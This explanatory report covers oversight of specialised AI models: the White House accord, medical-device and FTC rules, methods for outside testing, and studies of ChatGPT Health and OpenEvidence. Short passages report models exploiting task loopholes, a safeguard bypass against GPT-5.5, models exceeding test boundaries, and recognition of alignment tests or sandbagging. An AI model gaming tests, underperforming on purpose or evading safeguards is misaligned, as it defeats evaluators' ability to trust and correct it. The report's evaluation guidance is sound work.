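On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the process.

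The companies also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The auditor would assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that OpenAI's account reviews for GPT-Rosalind work as OpenAI designed them, without judging whether they are strict enough.

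The accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditors' reports go to the board committee. The four commitments do not mention publishing these reports or completing an audit before a release. They also do not define "independent", whereas the EU's Code does.

The accord could still lead to binding rules. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying it "may make sense to codify" the commitments over time.

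### When medical software is a device

Rules on medical software apply regardless of how much computing power went into a model. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software for clinicians in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

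- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

A language model can easily fail the last condition, because it can give a plausible explanation that may not be the real reason for its answer. A doctor would need to be able to check the recommendation against the patient's data and the medical evidence.

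The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, revised its non-binding guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

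EU law also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but it has no equivalent exemption for recommendations that a clinician can review. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs a certificate from an independent assessment body before it can be sold. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which include many medical devices, but its duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet.

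### How a statement of intended use can avoid review

Both systems depend on the maker's intention, so two products with the same abilities can differ in legal status. Google warns developers against using MedGemma's output directly for diagnosis. But if a company turns the model into a product that detects tumours in CT scans, that product is a device, and the company selling it is responsible for getting approval.

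OpenAI took a similar approach for consumers. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although users may still describe symptoms such as chest pain and ask what to do.

US regulators can look beyond such a statement to advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, and EU law counts promotional material as evidence of a product's purpose. A disclaimer of diagnosis in the terms of use would probably give little protection to a company that advertised accurate diagnoses. GPT-Rosalind is further from the boundary because OpenAI sells it for research and drug discovery, not for treating individual patients.

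### A regulator's case against a "robot lawyer"

Regulators can also act against professional AI products under ordinary consumer law. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The final order, issued in 2025, bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

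The case suggests that developers need evidence for claims about professional ability, even where no law requires a safety test before launch. But the FTC acted years after customers started paying for the service. Its case was also about the advertising, so a company that made no such claim could release an equally unreliable model without risking the same charge.

### Do these rules cover professional mistakes?

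The general-model rules arguably miss the harms that professionals are most likely to cause with AI. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only cases where a model helps with weapons, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If a model recommended a wrong dose that seriously injured one patient in each of 200 hospitals, the harm would fall outside the definition, because the injuries would be 200 separate incidents and a wrong dose fits none of these categories.

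The EU's Code is somewhat broader. It requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also mentions risks to public health, and lists false output and unreliable performance as possible sources of risk. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market. Most errors in legal or medical advice would not meet that test.

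The opposing argument is that existing law already covers these mistakes. Medical regulators review devices, courts hear malpractice claims, and lawyers answer for what they file even if a model wrote it. These rules also apply to small models, which the general-model laws mostly don't cover. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to accept leaving these mistakes to existing law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for those who deploy or use AI.

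This argument is strongest for products that a regulator reviews before sale, such as software that reads scans. It is weaker for general assistants that people use for medical or legal advice, because regulators and courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. It is also weak for research tools, because none of these rules clearly requires OpenAI to measure GPT-Rosalind's rate of fake citations before selling it to a drug company. Regulators would later examine the evidence for any resulting drug, but by then the company might have spent years on a false lead.

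## How can an outside researcher check a launch claim?

Outside researchers can test many launch claims themselves if they can use both the specialised model and its base. A biology laboratory might want to know, for example, whether GPT-Rosalind plans experiments better than the general model it already pays for. A fair test has seven steps:

1. Work out what kind of claim the developer is making.
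2. Get access to the specialised model and, if possible, its base.
3. Record the version and settings of each model, and keep them fixed.
4. Choose questions that neither model is likely to have seen, and check them for mistakes.
5. Hide the models' names from whoever grades the answers.
6. Give both models the same questions under the same conditions.
7. Report the difference together with its uncertainty.

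### What kind of claim is it?

Launch announcements often mix claims that need quite different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| A score | GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the credit on MedChemBench | Rerun the benchmark with the developer's settings |
| A comparison | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did better than GPT-5.5 on Labwork Bench | Run both models on the same questions |
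| A benefit in real work | Claude Science cut the time for one genetic analysis to about a tenth | Randomly assign real tasks to be done with or without the product |
| A safety property | GPT-6 Cyber left a forbidden service alone in 99.93% of runs | Give the model many chances to misbehave and count the failures |

To test whether a specialised model helps in real work, which no benchmark can establish, a laboratory could list its next 40 analyses and toss a coin for each one to decide whether the scientist uses that model or the general one. It would record the hours spent and have a colleague check the results. If scientists chose the model themselves, they would probably use the specialised one on the tasks that seemed to suit it, which would make it look better than it is.

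Checking a safety claim about rare failures takes many runs. If a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show that a model fails no more than 0.07% of the time, as OpenAI claims for GPT-6 Cyber, a tester would need about 4,300 runs with no failures.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on matching a test to a claim. It distinguishes between testing what a model can do at its best, comparing models, and testing safeguards. To find a model's best performance, the tester should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. A comparison should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model. A test of safeguards should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker the safeguards are meant to stop.

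The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, such as overstepping its permissions when nobody is attacking it, so it is less useful for checking claims like the one about GPT-6 Cyber.

### Routes to access

Testing is easiest when the developer has released the weights. A hospital can download both MedGemma and Gemma 3, run them on its own computers and keep the same versions for years. Anyone else who accepts the licences can repeat the test.

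GPT-Rosalind is harder to test because OpenAI has to approve each organisation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for customers, describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier offers the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier offers a version of the 5.5 model with different safeguards, as well as "GPT-6 Rosalind Research", which appears to be the customer name for GPT-Rosalind-6. Two laboratories could therefore both test GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and get different refusal rates, so testers should state which tier they used.

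Some universities arrange access for their own staff. WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would offer researchers GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace.

Since 15 October, academic laboratories have had another way to access GPT-Rosalind, the Rosalind Academic Plan, which OpenAI announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The plan is open to laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory must apply. Approved laboratories get up to 30 ChatGPT Business seats free for up to 12 months. The plan has no API access in its first phase, according to Sina Finance (2026), so researchers cannot use a script to send thousands of questions.

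A laboratory could still use the plan to compare GPT-Rosalind with a general model by putting the same questions to both. A Russian-language news article, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), reports that participants also get OpenAI's standard commercial models in ChatGPT Business. Putting 630 questions to each of the two models would take 1,260 entries, or 42 per person if 30 people shared the work.

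ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is a larger programme, but it covers general models, so researchers can use it to test those models but not to measure what a specialised one adds. It began as a pilot in July, and in November OpenAI announced in *Broadening access to AI for scientists* that it would expand to as many as 200,000 researchers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field, such as biology or computer science, in the past three years. Those accepted get three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months.

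| Route | Who can use it | What it permits | Main limitation for a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Paying customers | Automated tests of general models | No GPT-Rosalind without separate approval |
| Trusted access to GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations | Use in ChatGPT and Codex, and through the API if separately approved | Internal work by authorised staff only |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Approved laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind and general models in ChatGPT Business | No API |
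| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Eligible faculty and postdoctoral researchers | General models | No specialised model |
| Open weights | Anyone who accepts the licence | Full control of the model and its settings | Few specialised models have open weights |

OpenAI also offers supported API access to GPT-Rosalind for biodefence projects, including academic ones, though a project that only tested the model might not qualify.

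Anthropic has a comparable offer for academic and non-profit scientists. Its *Claude Team plan for scientists* includes Claude Science, is free at first, and allows each group 1 to 25 seats once Anthropic has verified the group's leader. A group could use the plan to test whether Claude Science's tools improve on an ordinary Claude model.

### What the contract allows

The rules for testing depend on which OpenAI product a researcher uses. OpenAI's *Business Terms* cover the API and business versions of ChatGPT, and separate terms of use cover services for individuals. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Business, which academic laboratories get through the Rosalind plan, falls under the Business Terms. A Plus seat is normally a product for individuals, so a researcher with one should check which terms apply.

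Before testing a model, researchers should check the terms of use for clauses that limit publishing performance results, forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, or restrict how they use the model's output. OpenAI does not say on its help pages for GPT-Rosalind and for academic researchers whether users may publish test results, so a laboratory that plans to publish should ask OpenAI for written confirmation that it may.

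A safety test might involve hundreds of requests about dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's monitoring could flag these as misuse, and the laboratory might lose its access halfway through. Sending OpenAI the purpose, dates and general content of the test in advance would reduce this risk.

The access conditions also make results harder to reproduce. An approved laboratory is not allowed to share its credentials with outsiders, so a sceptical researcher elsewhere would need their own approval to repeat the test. If the laboratory published its questions, settings and raw answers, that researcher could at least check the grading.

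### The settings can change the score

The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits it is tested with. In an extreme example, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September for ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working context.

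Both figures can be correct. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all run under the same conditions. The other harness is better for estimating what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's features. Giving either score without naming the harness would mislead readers.

Working context matters most in long tasks, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the record of a long investigation may eventually exceed that limit. Some harnesses use compaction, which shortens the record while keeping the details the model still needs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction.

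The number of tokens a model is allowed to use also affects its score. In a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising at the limit. For tasks that can be attempted repeatedly, it also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. An attack that works 5% of the time and costs $10 per attempt would cost an average of $200 per success, which many attackers could afford.

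For a comparison between GPT-Rosalind and a general model, a laboratory should record at least the following:

- the exact model name, the access tier and the dates of the test
- the reasoning setting and any limit on output length
- the standing instructions, tools and databases available to the model
- whether web search was on
- the number of attempts, and how the tester chose between them

It helps to alternate between the models on the same days, so that any change OpenAI makes to its service during the test affects both about equally.

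OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own app. This is reasonable for estimating what customers can do, since many use Codex. But a harness that a company designed around its own models may put a rival's model at a disadvantage, so evaluators who compare companies should also use a neutral harness.

### Which launch benchmarks can outsiders rerun?

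To reproduce a score, a researcher needs the questions, the correct answers or grading criteria, and the grading code.

| Benchmark | Questions and answers | Grading code | Can an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench | Public, with data files | Public | Yes |
| LABBench2 | Public tasks | Public | Yes |
| HealthBench | Public conversations and criteria | Public; a language model does the grading | Yes, ideally with the same grading model |
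| LifeSciBench | OpenAI planned to put parts on independent leaderboards | GPT-5.5 grades with experts' rubrics | Only any parts OpenAI has released |
| GeneBench | OpenAI planned to put parts on independent leaderboards | None named in the launch post | Only any parts OpenAI has released |
| MedChemBench | None offered in the November announcement | None offered in the announcement | Not from the announcement alone |

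OpenAI refers to a preprint about MedChemBench and describes what the problems are based on. A chemist could write similar problems from published papers and patents, but the scores would not be comparable with OpenAI's because the problems and the rules for partial credit would differ.

A successful rerun shows that the developer reported the score accurately, but not that the model would do equally well on new questions. The benchmarks that are easiest to rerun are also the most likely to have been in a model's training data, because anyone can download them. A laboratory may learn more by writing its own questions.

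### Finding questions the model has not seen

Private questions are one protection against contamination. A laboratory could base them on its own unpublished experiments, including failed ones, which rarely appear in journals. Running a question even once sends it to the developer's servers, so the laboratory should check beforehand how the developer may use what customers submit. OpenAI, for example, says it does not train on data from ChatGPT Business workspaces.

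Recent papers are another source. Astra has an April cutoff, for example, so it should not have learned results that first appeared in June. But some results published in June will have appeared months earlier as preprints or conference talks, so the tester should look for the earliest public version. The tester should also turn off web search, or the model may find the paper.

The strongest protection against memorised answers is a prospective experiment, in which the model makes its prediction before anyone knows the answer. A laboratory could ask both models which of 50 compounds will block a protein, store the dated predictions, and then test the compounds. Each question requires a real experiment, which is expensive, so a laboratory may manage only a few dozen.

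OpenAI also recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. For a question based on a paper, the tester could describe only the study's aim and ask for the sample size. If the model gives the exact number, it has probably seen the paper. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may remember the main finding but not the sample size.

### Checking the questions and the transcripts

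Benchmarks can contain questions with wrong answers, missing files or unfair scoring. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a well-known programming benchmark, are broken.

Errors on this scale distort comparisons as well as scores. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks would score 63%, and one that solves 80% would score 56%, so a real gap of 10 points would look like 7. A score above 70% would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass some of the faulty tasks with incorrect answers.

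A laboratory can estimate how many of a test's questions contain mistakes by having specialists check a random sample. If they found mistakes in 30 of 100 questions, the true rate would probably be between about 21% and 39%. The specialists should check the questions before seeing any model's answers, because otherwise they may look harder for mistakes in the questions that their preferred model got wrong.

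The tester should also read some of the model's work, especially on tasks where the model succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI systems can exploit loopholes in their tasks. A model might find a file that contains the answers, or write a program that passes the automatic checks without doing the task.

Checking whether a model succeeded by exploiting loopholes can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified the successes that came from exploiting loopholes, according to OpenAI.

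### Grading without knowing the model

Graders who know that an answer came from an expensive biology model may judge it more generously. The tester should remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and give each one a code. Some models can be recognised by the layout of their answers, so the tester should ask both models for the same format. Two specialists should independently grade at least some of the same answers, because frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria are unclear.

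Language models can do much of the grading. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects automated tests to be among the first that new outside evaluators run. Automated tests can handle many answers and be applied in similar ways to different models, but they have limitations. A sensible compromise is to have specialists grade a random sample blind and compare their marks with the automatic ones. A grading model from another company would also be better when comparing two OpenAI models with a rival's.

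### How many questions are enough?

The number of questions a test needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. Suppose a general model answers about 75% of questions correctly, and the laboratory would pay for the specialised model if it scored 5 percentage points higher.

The laboratory must also decide how often it is willing to be wrong. With a 5% significance level, it would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time if the models were equally good. With 80% power, it would detect a true 5-point difference 80% of the time. These common choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 in the formulas below.

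If each model gets its own separate set of questions, the number needed for each model is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / g²

Here p is the typical score and g is the gap to detect. With p = 0.75 and g = 0.05, n is about 1,180 questions per model, or 2,360 in total.

Using the same questions for both models is much more efficient. As with BixBench, the comparison then depends only on the questions that one model solves and the other does not. If q is the share of such questions, the number needed is roughly:

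n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × q / g²

If the models differ on 20% of the questions, the test needs about 630 questions. In a typical result, the specialised model alone would solve about 79 and the general model alone about 47. The tester can estimate the share of questions on which the models differ by running a pilot with 100 questions.

Detecting a smaller gap takes far more questions, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed. With the same 20% disagreement, detecting the 1.2-point lead that OpenAI reported for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on GeneBench would take about 11,000 questions. Few laboratories could write that many or would have a practical reason to care about such a small lead.

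The formulas assume that the questions are independent, which is not true when several concern the same experiment. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has three questions about each protocol, and a model that misunderstands the protocol may get all three wrong. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of r, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With three questions per protocol and a correlation of 0.5, the laboratory would need twice as many.

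Asking each question several times shows how consistent a model is on those questions and gives a steadier score, but it adds no information about how the model would do on other questions.

### Two examples of careful reporting

In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared an open-weight model with a version they had trained further on materials science. They wrote 330 multiple-choice problems based on real studies, some of which were unpublished, and fixed the questions and answers before testing any model. Both models had the same prompts, settings and output limits, and answered each problem 16 times.

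They estimated the uncertainty of a score with the bootstrap. A program draws 330 problems at random from the original 330, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the score on that set. It does this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. This method works well when answers can earn partial credit, as they could here, because it doesn't need a formula that assumes every answer is either right or wrong.

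Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models using a paired permutation test. For each problem, a program randomly decides whether to swap the two models' scores, then recalculates the overall gap. If random swapping rarely produces a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They called differences that did not pass this test "unresolved", which is more accurate than calling the models equal.

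The main weakness is that the same researchers created both the benchmark and the specialised model, and used the benchmark to guide training. An outside group could use the same method, and readers would have less reason to doubt its results.

A much smaller study shows how to follow OpenAI's advice. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) compared three general models on five difficult clinical cases. The researchers gave each model a single prompt through the API, with no tools or second attempts, and acknowledged that tools might have improved the answers.

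The researchers also addressed each hazard in OpenAI's playbook. Clinicians wrote new cases with synthetic patient data, which reduced the risk of contamination. No model refused a case. Clinicians made the final grading decisions, so a model could not benefit by fooling an automatic grader. The study did not test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it recognises a test.

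Ismail and colleagues say that five cases are too few to rank the models. They also kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%, so the scores reflect difficult cases rather than ordinary practice. They do not say in their methods whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer.

### What to put in the report

OpenAI recommends that an evaluation report include the following details, unless there is a security or confidentiality reason to leave them out.

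| Item | In a test of GPT-Rosalind, this would include |
|---|---|
| The claim | Whether the test compares models, estimates the best possible performance or examines safeguards |
| The content | What skills the questions require and where they came from |
| The tested system | Model, access tier, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards |
| The budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost |
| Elicitation | What the tester did to get the best performance, and how closely the set-up matches real use |
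| Validity checks | Refusals, contamination, loopholes and signs that the model recognised the test, and how these affected the score |

The list would be more useful if it also included a confidence interval. Without one, a report could cover every item and still present a two-point lead on 100 questions as a real difference, when it could be due to chance.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, and its playbook discusses at length tests that underestimate a model. But the stronger testing it recommends also reveals dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In one of the playbook's examples, experts from the AI Security Institute used Codex to build a custom harness and found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided.

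### What outsiders cannot check alone

Some claims depend on information that only the developer has. An outsider can look for signs that a model has memorised a question, but only the developer can search the training data. An outsider also cannot confirm which base model OpenAI used for the first GPT-Rosalind.

To measure what a model knows about topics it refuses to discuss, researchers need a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gives such versions to some outside testers, but there are good reasons to restrict access. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test, partly because of how the tests were configured.

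Checking a model for deception or sandbagging may require access to its reasoning as well as its answers. METR and Apollo Research have had access to both in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, the model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. A researcher who saw only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

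Outside researchers also need access from the developer to test a model before its release. OpenAI has given selected outside laboratories early versions of its models since GPT-4, but other researchers have to wait for the launch.

The free academic programmes do not solve these problems. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that researchers who study AI itself want model weights and training data, which OpenAI's programme does not provide. These researchers argue that limited access makes independent evaluation harder. OpenAI and Anthropic say that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse.

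An outside researcher can only partly check the reported claim that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory with access to both models could ask them several hundred ordinary biology questions that neither refuses. A large difference in scores under the same settings would cast doubt on the claim, although hidden instructions could also cause one. Similar scores would fit the claim but would not prove it, because two different models can perform equally well. An evaluator inside OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the weights directly, and could publish the result without revealing them.

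## What have independent tests found?

The most detailed outside evidence on specialised AI comes from medicine, partly because doctors and patients can use many of the products without a developer's approval. The studies help establish whether a product does what its maker claimed and, separately, whether it does better than the general models available at the time.

In 2024, researchers at Stanford University put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as avoiding invented citations. Between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the tool, were false or cited a source that did not support them. The tools fell short of the advertising claim but still did better than GPT-4, a leading general model at the time. Both the tools and the general models have changed since, so those rates are weak evidence about current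 products.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

One purpose of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer feature, is to suggest how urgently a person should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this advice, which doctors call triage, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, whether relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. Three doctors set the correct level of urgency.

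For half of the cases, the doctors accepted only one level as correct. ChatGPT Health did worst at the two extremes.

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), telling the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. This error rate drew wide attention, but it comes from only four cases describing two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and the other with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health made the error in 28 of 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%). In a supplementary test of four textbook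 emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such error in 128 responses.

These results are good evidence that ChatGPT Health could repeatedly misjudge a serious asthma attack. They can't be used to estimate how often it misses emergencies in general, because two patients, even in many variants, are too few to represent all emergencies. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies but had trouble when the advice depended on how long a patient could safely wait.

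OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson quoted by Medical Economics said that people normally use ChatGPT Health in a conversation, where they can answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers had asked for one recommendation based on a single message. The spokesperson added that only a limited number of users had access and that OpenAI was still improving the product's safety.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, so they ran the 60 original cases, without the variants, through six general models. With the original instructions, which forced them to choose one of four letters, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote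 the same cases as ordinary messages from patients and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%.

The increase seems to come largely from the grading. Every free-text error was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to fit into a scale with no option between "24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also gave more urgent advice that depended on something it asked the patient to check or report, and a single-message test can't measure what would have happened next.

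The format had the opposite effect in a smaller experiment by the same team, using an asthma case they had written. Three of the five models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when they could answer freely. OpenAI is therefore right that the test format can greatly change the result, but neither experiment shows that free conversation makes the advice safer.

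The objection also does little to explain another fault that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with details of a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. The answer format was the same both times, and the laboratory results had no bearing on the patient's risk of suicide. The researchers tested 14 versions of suicidal patients' cases, and the banner appeared for only 4.

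ChatGPT Health did not do noticeably better than general models. On the 60 cases without variants, its answers fell within the doctors' acceptable range 80.0% of the time, compared with an average of 81.8% for the six general models under the same instructions. ChatGPT Health answered each case once, so its score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the test could not detect a modest difference in either direction.

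General models make the same kind of mistake on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test on questions about breathing problems, in which ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Asking a model how sure it is may not help catch these mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in all 23.

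### Opposite results for the same clinical tool

OpenEvidence, a company outside the large AI labs, offers doctors a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. Two groups of researchers have compared the tool with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that general models did better than specialised clinical tools. A later version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives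 the scores on two of the study's three tests. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. On OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

The general models also led on the third test, which used real questions from clinicians. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

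One referee wrote in the journal's published *Peer Review File* that the study's first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design and inferences, though its main observation might be "directionally correct". Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, calls the study contested and points out that there is little real-world evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

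*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a clear advantage for OpenEvidence over newer general models. The study used 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each comparison, a doctor from the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers side by side and said which was better on five criteria. In total, 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons.

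On accuracy, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%, and rated the rest about equal. The researchers summarise results like this as a win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. The results for accuracy, averaged over all opponents, were:

| System | Win difference on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
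|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points | +18.4 to +30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points | −9.3 to +6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points | −9.5 to +5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points | −29.1 to −13.3 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and the quality of its sources.

The main concern is OpenEvidence's role in the study. Its users supplied the questions, and the company emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.2% completed it. About half of the respondents had an OpenEvidence account and may have been used to its style. OpenEvidence also won among doctors without an account, but by a smaller margin. The researchers are not affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, kept the systems' names hidden while carrying it out, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

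It is also unclear how well a quick preference measures accuracy. Doctors spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison, which is enough to judge whether an answer sounds right but rarely enough to check it against the literature. In the main analysis, doctors saw the answers without their citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, so they must have judged the sources partly from how the text described them. The pattern was similar for doctors who did see citations.

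GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of comparisons, and the doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

The two groups may have disagreed because their questions and grading differed. Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier study took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask the two tools different kinds of questions. The earlier study also had 12 graders from one institution, who scored each answer separately and were not matched to questions by specialty.

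The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, though, because both groups also used HealthBench questions. On these, GPT beat OpenEvidence by 25 points in the earlier study. When Feng and colleagues showed doctors answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence again came first on accuracy, with a win difference of 14.1 points. The systems had changed between the studies, but the grading method probably matters more. HealthBench rubrics give credit for specific points in an answer, whereas a doctor comparing two answers can also reward good judgement or a clear layout. A hospital choosing between the tools would need to decide which of these qualities matter to it, and neither study measured patient outcomes.

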